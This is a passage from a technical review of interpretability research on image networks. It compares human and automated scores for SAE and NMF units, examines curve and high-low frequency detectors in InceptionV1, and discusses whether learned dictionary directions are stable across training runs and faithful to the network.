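The two-choice test measures whether people can find a common pattern in a unit's top images and recognise it in a new one, which Colin and colleagues call visual coherence. This is only one meaning of "interpretable". Someone might pick the right photograph without being able to say what the pattern is or where it appears. People may also recognise a unit but fail to predict what the network will do, as happened with the participants who used CRAFT's groups on photographs of foxes.

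*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the choice between two photographs with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In one, participants study a unit's examples, with heat maps that show where it was active, and then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. In the other, they describe the unit in their own words. A language-image model scores how well each description fits the examples, and a separate measure compares different people's descriptions.

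The units were SAE directions from six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 participants. On a scale where clicking at random scores 50, a medium-sized transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, while four newer models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's units, yet it had the lowest clicking score, and people agreed least about what its units were.

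The choice of task may also affect which units seem easy. Across the six models, participants did better when a model's units were active in small, well-defined areas of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among individual units in the two-choice test and found no reliable one. A unit active in one small area is easier to point to. But the 0.91 correlation is based on averages for only six models, so the difference in results may not be due to the task alone.

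The researchers used SAE directions because they consider single channels too polysemantic to test fairly. Their results therefore rank networks but don't show whether people would point to or name SAE directions more accurately than channels.

### An automated test of similarity

Experiments with human participants are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Testing several dictionaries for every layer would cost many times more.

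In 2023, Klindt and colleagues proposed a similarity score that can be computed without human participants. It is the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's five most activating images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an existing image network responds to two images.

To see whether this matched human judgement, Klindt and colleagues built a simulated participant. For each of the two new photographs in a trial, it finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating examples, then picks the photograph with the closer match. They compared its choices with the human choices that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for a ResNet50. They measured agreement by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in the later ones.

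They therefore applied the index only to an early layer of their ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. The k-means cluster centres scored higher than the channels and higher than the directions from PCA, NMF and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. The SAE directions scored between the channels and the k-means cluster centres. The best SAE average was −0.0188 and the k-means average was −0.0159, in arbitrary units where higher is better.

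These methods came in a different order in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where human participants recognised NMF's groups at least as well as k-means clusters. That experiment used a late layer and larger photographs, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The index's bias toward clusters may also explain part of the difference.

The simulated participant recognised the clusters that Klindt and colleagues found better than the channels, even in an untrained network, where it did well by comparing only the average colour of the images. Comparing the images' class labels worked better after training than before.

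An untrained network has learned no features, so it can't have learned to store them in superposition. Clustering its activations still produces more uniform sets of images than its channels do, because pictures with similar colours produce similar activations even when the weights are random. So an advantage for directions over channels is not by itself evidence of superposition. Colin and colleagues tested only trained networks, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from training.

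### Scores for SAEs that do not agree

Researchers who train SAEs on vision models use many other scores, often without checking them against human judgement. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these scores. They trained three kinds of SAE on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs, for 27 combinations.

| Score | What it measures |
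| --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | How accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations |
| Sparsity | The share of dictionary entries that are active |
| Distance from the data | How far each direction lies from the nearest real activation |
| Coherence | The cosine similarity of the two most similar directions |
| Connectivity | The share of pairs of entries that are ever active in the same image |
| Monosemanticity | How similar the images that activate an entry are to one another |
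| Caption-based score | How well a description of an entry predicts its activations |

If these scores all measured interpretability, each pair should rise and fall together, or move in opposite directions when a low value is better for only one of them. Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those had the wrong sign. For example, SAEs with fewer active entries tended to have more nearly identical directions, although in theory an SAE's dictionary should be sparse and have little overlap. The monosemanticity and caption-based scores, which are meant to measure interpretability most directly, did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other score.

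Some of this disagreement may come from the SAEs rather than the scores. About half of the 12,288 dictionary entries were active at each position in the ordinary SAEs, and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs, so neither type was sparse in the usual sense. Connectivity was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varied too little to track anything.

It is also odd that the ordinary SAEs had a coherence of exactly 0.2111 for two different vision models on all three sets of photographs. This would be an unlikely coincidence if training had changed the two directions concerned, so they may have kept their random starting values. The comparison should be repeated with sparser, better-trained SAEs before anyone concludes that the scores can never agree.

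### A score based on captions

The caption-based score adapts a method from work on language models. Chiaburu and colleagues divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and use a captioning model to describe each square. To score a dictionary entry, they give a language model the captions for five images that strongly activate the entry, along with the entry's activation in each square. The language model writes a short description of what the entry seems to detect, then uses it to predict the entry's activations in ten other images, five that activate it strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

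In one test, the average score was 0.35. It fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so the language model was getting information from the original captions.

To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same task with real images instead of captions. The task covered two dictionary entries, one for tree branches and one for water. They excluded people whose descriptions were vague or missing, which left 16 participants. They also set aside six of the 20 images because the entry wasn't active in them. On the other 14, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62.

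With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to strong. The correlation is also across images rather than dictionary entries, so it suggests that the images people found hard to predict were hard for the language model too. But the score is meant to tell interpretable entries from uninterpretable ones, and an experiment with two entries, both fairly easy to describe, can't show whether it ranks entries as people would.

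### Opposite answers about the same network

Chiaburu and colleagues also used two of the scores to compare SAE directions with the network's own axes in four layers of DINOv2. Higher is better on both scores.

| Layer | Monosemanticity, own axes | Monosemanticity, SAE | Caption-based score, own axes | Caption-based score, SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
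| 5 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.277 | 0.397 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 0.297 |
| Final | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.276 | 0.349 |

In layer 2, the network's own axes and the SAE directions score almost the same. In the other layers, the network's own axes have the higher monosemanticity score and the SAE directions have the higher caption-based score. Someone who reported only monosemanticity would therefore conclude that the SAE had made the network harder to interpret, the opposite of the conclusion they would draw from the caption-based score alone.

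The caption-based comparison is least reliable in the early layers. Chiaburu and colleagues had to leave out 181 of the network's own axes in layer 2 and 167 in layer 5, because the real and predicted activations were all zero. In the final layer they left out only two, but the scores still conflict.

A claim that one kind of unit is more interpretable than another means little unless we know which score it is based on. The claim is more convincing if scores that measure different things agree, and if at least one of them comes from people. Colin and colleagues found an advantage for NMF directions using a score that came from people. To find out whether scores that measure different things agree, someone would have to compare the same channels and directions by asking people to point to them and name them.

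## What each kind of unit shows about known features of InceptionV1

Scores for whole dictionaries are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which features a layer contains. Curve detectors allow a more direct comparison because researchers have described this same small family of InceptionV1 features as channels, as SAE directions and as a block. Researchers can also draw test curves at any angle, so they know what a curve detector should respond to.

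### Ten channels that detect curves

For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten channels, which they call neurons, in an early layer called mixed3b. Each channel responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and less strongly as a curve rotates away from that orientation. They tested the channels in several ways to persuade researchers who doubted that networks contain meaningful features.

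Optimised images for these channels always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded differences between the images. Photographs were more ambiguous, because many of those that most activated channel 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. But the researchers worked out exactly which of the previous layer's activations had raised the channel's value before the ReLU, and these represented the curves in the photographs.

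Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated channel 379. The four categories were curves near its preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from it, and images without a curve. The strongest activations came from curves, but weaker ones came from a mixture of images. Strong activations are very rare, so the researchers estimated how much each category contributed to the channel's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of it. Cammarata and colleagues put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images. Attribution did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but 55% is weaker support for their claim that the channel has no other meaningful function.

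"Curve Detectors" measured the channels' tuning to orientation by rotating photographs that activated one of them and recording all ten. Each channel's response rose and fell in a bell shape, and as one channel stopped responding, another started. The paper also used drawn curves to vary one property at a time. The best drawings activated a channel up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the channels tolerated a wide range of radii. Sharp angles produced weaker responses than rounded shapes. However, the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

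In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used the network's weights to work out how it computes these responses. They then used the core ideas of that algorithm to write the weights of a new network by hand. The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the real ones, across a range of radii and orientations.

### The orientations between the channels

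The ten channels leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. This is partly because mixed3b also has double curve detectors, which each respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs to look for directions that respond to these orientations alone. Layers such as mixed3b apply filters of several sizes in parallel branches and stack the resulting channels. Earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, so Gorton trained an SAE on that branch of mixed3b, with eight times as many directions as channels. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. Training ended after the SAE had processed five billion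 sets of activations.

Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the SAE's directions closely matched the known curve channels, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The latter are evidence that the gaps came from looking only at channels.

The SAEs also separated some polysemantic channels into simpler parts. Channel 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side, and the SAE found one direction for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. A previous attempt to classify channel 44 of conv2d1, an earlier layer, had failed, but an SAE divided the channel into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

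The most detailed example is channel 359, a double curve detector. The SAE divided it mainly into three directions, one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third direction became less active and the other two became more active.

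This result fits Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty would favour the single directions anyway because, as Dalili and Mahdavi explain, one direction pointing straight at the activations incurs a smaller penalty than two that add up to them. A stronger penalty therefore makes the SAE more likely to drop a direction that the two curves share, whether or not the network uses it.

Restricting the SAE to one branch also hid some features. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, many of its directions were spread across several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but no direction had more than about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. Gorton describes the work as "a very early report" that gives examples without systematically testing how typical they are.

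### One block for every orientation

An SAE fills the gaps by adding more detectors, each for a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues argue that the channels and the SAE directions are fragments of one curve manifold. They trained a block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 directions, far more than a circle needs. When they tested it on drawn curves, one block stayed active at every orientation. They don't name the layer, but they compare this result directly with the channels and the SAE directions.

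As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the reconstructed activations follows a closed path. Fel and colleagues divided this path into Fourier modes, which are circular movements at different speeds. If θ is the curve's orientation, the first mode follows the point (cos θ, sin θ), which goes round a circle once. The second follows (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which goes round twice, and the third goes round three times. Adding enough modes of suitable sizes and directions reproduces any closed path.

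The first three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's contribution. Each mode occupies its own plane, so the three span six dimensions. The path is therefore more complicated than the flat circle one might expect for a single angle.

### Curves that face opposite ways

In the second mode, curves 180 degrees apart share a point. The coordinate cos 2θ is 1 at both 0 and 180 degrees, and −1 at both 90 and 270 degrees. A channel that depended only on this coordinate would respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues use this to explain an earlier observation that some families of curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

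The paper cites *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* for this observation, but in it Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say only that some families of rotated features repeat at 180 degrees because of symmetry. Line detectors are the obvious example, since a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. The ten curve channels in mixed3b don't repeat in this way, but Cammarata and colleagues found a weaker repetition in the two layers before it. Curve detectors in those layers respond strongly at one orientation and weakly at the opposite one, which the researchers call an echo.

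A mixture of the first two modes can produce an echo. Suppose a channel computes 0.5 cos θ + cos 2θ and then applies the ReLU. Its activation is 1.5 at 0 degrees, 0 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. The second mode could therefore account for the echoes, although Fel and colleagues didn't test this on the channels that have them.

### Ruling out noise

Variance in the higher modes is not by itself evidence of structure, because Fourier modes can reproduce any closed path and even random noise has some variance in every mode. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the block's response to its actual input from the network with its responses to two artificial inputs. The first artificial input kept only the first mode of the actual input. The second added random noise to that mode, with as much variance as everything they had removed.

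| Share of variance (%) | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First mode only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First mode plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The block's second and third modes were more than 300 times as large as noise would produce. They must come from the network, whose raw response contains proportionally more of them than the block does. The block can't have created them, because it was active at every orientation. Its output was therefore a linear function of its input, and a linear function can't turn a first mode into a second.

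### Higher modes from narrow detectors

The higher modes could also come from the channels' narrow tuning, which the comparison with noise leaves out. A channel that responded to orientation as cos θ would have only a first mode, but it would respond to half of all orientations. A narrower response needs higher modes. For example, cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ makes a good curve detector after a ReLU, because it is 3 at 0 degrees, falls to 0 at 45 degrees and stays close to or below 0 for all orientations further away.

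The sizes of the modes fit this explanation well. A bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of 20 degrees has about 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of its variance in the first four modes. A family of channels with this response would have the same shares, whatever orientations they preferred. The network's raw response has 44%, 26%, 17% and 7%. The width is also realistic. Such a response almost disappears 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, and Cammarata and colleagues found that channel 379 was usually inactive for curves further away than that.

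This match means that either a continuous curve feature or a set of separate, narrowly tuned detectors would produce the higher modes, so the modes aren't evidence for the continuous feature over the separate detectors. The match doesn't prove that the ten channels produce the modes, since other channels respond to curves too. The block's larger first mode also means that the block represents orientation more smoothly than the network does and loses some of the sharpness of the individual detectors.

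Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of SAE curve detectors comes from the method, not the network. That may be true of the directions an SAE adds, but it can't be true of the ten curve-detector channels, because no decomposition method produced them. The network itself applies its ReLU to each one separately.

The block shortens the description of the family by replacing ten channels, several double curve detectors and the additional SAE directions with one unit and an angle. This leaves a person fewer things to name, but the block itself has 16 directions. Fel and colleagues measured description length in bits only for DINOv3, so they don't show how much shorter the description of curves is.

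### Groups that detect fine and coarse patterns

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert and colleagues, 2021) describes another family of channels in InceptionV1. These 15 channels are in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, and respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. A typical photograph that activates them shows a microphone's metal mesh in front of a blurred background. Like the curve channels, each prefers a different orientation, and the group covers the full 360 degrees, which no single channel does.

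Schubert and colleagues factorised the detectors' input weights, rather than activations, to learn how the network builds these detectors. They used a one-sided version of NMF. Each group's weights on the earlier channels had to be zero or positive, but its spatial pattern could include negative numbers because the group might excite a detector in one place and inhibit it in another.

Two groups described most of the connections. Optimised images showed fine patterns for one group and coarse patterns for the other. When the researchers drew patterns of different frequencies, the first group responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector combines the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement, with one group exciting it where the other inhibits it. Each group has weights on several channels, so someone reading the channels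 one at a time would have to notice that those in the same group had the same role.

InceptionV1's architecture might have made this result too easy to find, because it first reduces the number of channels between the two layers, a step already similar to a factorisation. But Schubert and colleagues found matching groups in three other networks, including some without this reduction.

The number of groups depends more on the method. The two groups have almost exactly opposite spatial patterns, so a single group with positive weights for fine patterns and negative weights for coarse ones would describe the connections nearly as well, but the constraint on the channel weights rules it out. The separate responses to drawn patterns show that both halves are meaningful, but not that they function as two units in the network.

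### Whether later layers use the block

The high-low frequency detectors also show why the network's weights don't easily settle the dispute about curves. Boundary detectors in mixed3b often respond the same way regardless of which side has the finer pattern. For example, channel 345 has strong positive weights on both left-facing and right-facing detectors. Adding the responses of two detectors that face opposite ways cancels their first and third modes and doubles the second. Adding up pairs of channels and using the family's second mode are therefore two descriptions of the same calculation in channel 345.

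Olah and colleagues traced similar connections from curve detectors. A later curve detector receives positive weights from earlier ones at the same orientation and negative weights from those at the opposite orientation. Circle detectors combine curves at every orientation. Diagrams of these connections link individual channels because a convolutional layer always assigns its weights to channels, so the diagrams would look the same if the network were using a continuous curve feature.

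Changing the activations would be more informative. Fel and colleagues call their analysis of InceptionV1 and DINOv3 "purely statistical", and they moved activations within a block only in SDXL, the image generator. A similar experiment on curves could start with a curve drawn at 0 degrees, replace only the block's contribution with its contribution for a curve at 90 degrees, and run the rest of the network. If the block contains the orientation information that later layers use, the circle detectors in mixed4a, the next layer, should respond as they do to a curve drawn at 90 degrees. Replacing the contribution of a random set of 16 directions should have much less effect.

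This would still not separate the block's effect from that of the ten channels, because changing the block changes the channels too. The researchers would have to repeat the replacement and then reset the ten channels to their values for 0 degrees. If the later detectors still responded as if the curve were at 90 degrees, they would be using information from the wider family, such as the double curve detectors. If they went back to responding as if it were at 0 degrees, they would be relying mostly on the ten channels, and the block would mainly be a convenient summary of those channels.

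The reverse experiment would keep the block's contribution at 0 degrees and change everything else in the layer to its value for 90 degrees. Any response to the new orientation would come from information the block leaves out. Some response seems likely, because the block captures less of the higher modes than the network's activations contain.

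## Whether the units belong to the network or to the method

The dispute over curve detectors is one case of a general objection to fitted units. NMF set to find six groups returns six even from a matrix of random numbers, and an SAE with 4,096 directions returns 4,096 whatever the network has learned. Finding a group or direction is therefore not evidence that the network is organised the same way.

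Researchers have two main ways to answer this objection. They can repeat the fit and see whether the same unit comes back, or remove the unit and see whether the network's output changes.

### Two exact answers for the same activations

Suppose the earlier layer has channels for floppy ears, fur and whiskers, and the activations at three positions are (2, 2, 3), (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6). Weighted sums of the dog recipe (2, 1, 0) and the cat recipe (0, 1, 3) reproduce all three exactly. So do weighted sums of the recipes (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), which are the activations at two of the positions.

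| Position | Strength of dog (2, 1, 0) | Strength of cat (0, 1, 3) | Strength of mixture (4, 3, 3) | Strength of mixture (2, 3, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 6) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Infinitely many pairs in between also work, such as (6, 4, 3) and (2, 4, 9). They all have zero error, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. NMF returns whichever pair it reaches from its starting values.

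The choice of pair changes the explanation. Suppose the Labrador score rises by 1 per unit of floppy ears, falls by 0.5 per unit of whiskers and doesn't depend on fur. Over the three positions, the dog group contributes 8 and the cat group −6, while the two mixtures contribute 3.3 and −1.3. Both pairs total 2, but the opposing contributions are much larger when the units are the dog and cat groups.

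### Positions where one group acts alone

A position that contains only a dog, such as (4, 2, 0), determines one of the two recipes. Its whisker activation is zero, and non-negative contributions can't cancel, so every recipe active there must have no whiskers. In an exact factorisation into two groups, the recipes must also lie in the plane that the activations span. The only recipe in that plane without whiskers is (2, 1, 0), apart from rescaled versions. A position with only a cat determines the other recipe in the same way.

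This works because each recipe lacks a channel that the other uses. If the recipes were (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), positions with one animal would not be enough. For example, (2, 1, 1) is a third of (5, 2, 0) plus a third of (1, 1, 3), so NMF could return (5, 2, 0) in place of (2, 1, 1).

Even in the easier case, the ambiguity returns if we ask for a third group. A recipe of (2, 2, 3) could account on its own for the position where the dog and cat overlap, again with no error. In a real layer, nobody knows the right number of groups or which positions contain only one group. Deep layers may have few such positions, because the activations at each position depend on a large part of the image.

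### Fitting the units again

Even when exact recovery isn't guaranteed, a method might return much the same units every time. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, measured this for PCA, k-means and NMF. They used the penultimate layers of three image networks and ten ImageNet classes, fitted each method to different subsets of the images, and matched up the resulting directions. These are the averages for ResNet50, where a lower instability score means that the matched directions were more alike:

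| Method | Reconstruction error | Strengths equal to zero | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

One likely reason for PCA's instability is that a small change in the images can rotate two components within their shared plane when they account for nearly the same amount of variation. NMF's much lower score suggests that the ambiguity in the three-position example may be less severe in practice.

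SAEs are a harder case. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They paired directions from different runs to maximize the average cosine similarity, and used that average as the stability score. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 directions. Convex NMF, like semi-NMF, accepts negative activations. The relaxed archetypal SAE is their own method.

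| Method | Stability (1 = identical) | Variance reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% |
| SAE with a penalty on total strength | 0.71 | 84% |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% |

Changing 5% or 10% of the images had a similar effect. In one example, no direction in another run had a similarity above 0.58 to the second most important TopK direction for rabbits.

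Fel and colleagues take an average score of about 0.5 as a first sign that half the directions survive a change of seed and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had moved by 60 degrees. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at the individual similarities in language models and found a cluster of close matches and a cluster of poor ones.

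Paulo and Belrose's main experiment used two SAEs with 32,768 directions each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order. They matched the SAEs' encoders and decoders separately, and counted a direction as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of directions qualified. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 directions per SAE, 30% did. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in each appeared in none of the other eight.

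The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more directions could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Directions with clear labels didn't always reappear. One direction seemed to detect abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active, but its similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10.

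### Tying directions to real activations

An archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of positions would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version allows each direction a small correction, which lets the SAE reconstruct the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

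This constraint can produce the same wrong answer on every run. In the three-position example, it would rule out the dog and cat recipes, because neither is an average of the three positions. The only exact answer left would be the pair of mixtures, (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), so every run would return them even if the network had separate dog and cat features. If the data included positions with only a dog or only a cat, the constraint would select the right recipes, even in the case that NMF leaves open, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3).

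The way the directions are initialized may also contribute to the high stability score. In the published pseudocode, they start at cluster centres, so runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary. SAE runs normally start from different random directions.

A better test is whether the method finds objects that the researchers put there. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages. Each collage combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different kinds of gem. They trained dictionaries on a network's activations for these images and checked how accurately a single direction could tell whether each object was present. For ResNet50, the archetypal SAE scored 96%, semi-NMF 83% and the TopK SAE 82%. Always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the number of objects in the set. The other methods therefore recovered rather little,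 while the archetypal SAE's higher score is evidence that it finds the objects as well as being stable.

### Different dictionaries for the same manifold

Bhalla and colleagues argue that unstable dictionaries aren't necessarily wrong. If a concept varies along a manifold, many sets of directions can span or tile it, so different seeds may lead to "different but equally valid decompositions".

Shifted tilings of circles can't explain why some directions' nearest counterparts have a similarity of only 0.1 or 0.3. If two dictionaries each tile a circle with 12 evenly spaced directions, they can be at most 15 degrees out of step, so every direction has a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.97. With four directions, the worst case is 45 degrees and a similarity of 0.71, which still passes a threshold of 0.7. Subspaces with many more dimensions could explain this instability, because even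 hundreds of directions leave wide gaps there.

Two dictionaries that validly describe the same manifold may have different directions, but those directions should span the same subspace, whereas unreliable training should make the subspaces differ too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a direction stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the directions were stable and 10% were unstable. Training on up to ten times as much data left about 8% unstable.

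Gerasimov and colleagues then found the axes that best summarised the unstable directions in one run. These axes also described the unstable directions in other runs accurately, so the unstable directions from different runs lay in much the same region, even though each run divided it differently. By their measure, the region has roughly 460 dimensions, about 60% of the layer's 768. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a direction's squared length on average, so some overlap is inevitable, and agreement on the first few axes is more informative.

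They also built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but a direction learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Ambiguity within a subspace is therefore enough to produce unstable directions, though Gerasimov and colleagues say this doesn't prove that it causes all of them. The share of stable directions collapsed in an untrained GPT-2, even though descriptions of its SAE directions could still score highly.

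None of this shows that the shared region consists of concept manifolds, which usually have only a few dimensions. To test this, researchers could regroup each SAE's directions separately, then check whether the groups from different runs span the same small subspaces and vary with the same variables, such as the day of the week.

Even if they do, the directions inside a group remain arbitrary, like the axes inside a block. The dog and cat recipes span the same plane as the two mixtures, so comparing subspaces would not distinguish the two pairs.

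### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error even when most of its directions are wrong, although low error is the usual evidence that a dictionary is sound. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known features. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

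When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

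Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models while keeping some of their parts random. One version fixed the directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third let each direction move only as long as its similarity to its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. Their headline scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
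| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions can move far enough from their starting values to reach a similarity of 0.6 to a given feature. In Gemma 2 2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The results are strong evidence that the scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one, but they don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

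The restriction came from an observation that SAE directions often stay near their starting values while the loss falls. This could also explain part of the difference between seeds, since directions that start at different random values and hardly move will end up different.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also found that SAEs can reconstruct data well without learning the correct features. They used larger artificial datasets, whose features were correlated and hierarchical. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose directions one at a time to account for what the earlier ones left unexplained, improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference between features rather than learning the true features. This suggests a more flexible encoder can make the problem worse.

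Results from vision models support the same conclusion. In all 27 combinations that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, the SAEs reconstructed at least 89% of the variance, but the average caption-based score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Low scores can also come from poor captions, so they don't prove that the directions are wrong.

A direction can also describe the activations correctly and have no effect on the output. Fel and colleagues' 2023 comparison gives the example of a St Bernard on grass. The grass may account for much of the layer's activity without helping the network recognise the dog. Suppose a grass channel has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0 in the St Bernard score, while a muzzle channel has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. A reconstruction from the grass channel alone would preserve 99% of the squared activation but lose everything the two channels contribute to the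 score.

### Deleting and inserting units

Deletion tests, like the one that checked CRAFT's importance ranking, measure the effect on the output directly. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues removed NMF groups in order of importance and plotted the class score as it fell. They scored each ranking by the area under this curve, where a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts with every group's strength at zero and restores the groups one at a time. Another test removes random sets of groups and checks whether the changes in the output match the estimated importance.

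Fel and colleagues prove that activation-times-gradient and three other attribution methods give the best possible ranking in the penultimate layer, where they calculate each group's contribution to the class score exactly. In earlier layers of ResNet50, the methods' estimates were generally less accurate.

These experiments compared ways of ranking the NMF groups, not ways of dividing the activations. In the three-position example, if the layer feeds directly into the Labrador score, deleting the dog group lowers the score by 8, and deleting the mixture (4, 3, 3) lowers it by 3.3. Attribution predicts both changes exactly, so both pairs of groups pass the test.

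Setting a group to zero can also create activations that the network does not normally receive, so part of the effect may come from the unusual input. Comparing the deletion with a similar change along other directions helps control for this. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable directions for every stable one, because unstable directions were active less than half as often. Removing the stable ones still harmed GPT-2's predictions much more. An unstable direction is therefore usually a poor candidate for an important part of the computation, even if its label is convincing.

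Measuring several outputs can distinguish between groups that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose the tiger-cat score depends only on whiskers and rises by 1 per unit. Deleting the dog group then lowers the Labrador score by 8 and leaves the cat score unchanged, while deleting the mixture (4, 3, 3) lowers the Labrador score by 3.3 and the cat score by 4. Deleting the buzzsaw group from the CoinRun network had a specific effect, like deleting the dog group here. A group that mixed buzzsaws with enemies would probably have affected both kinds of failure.
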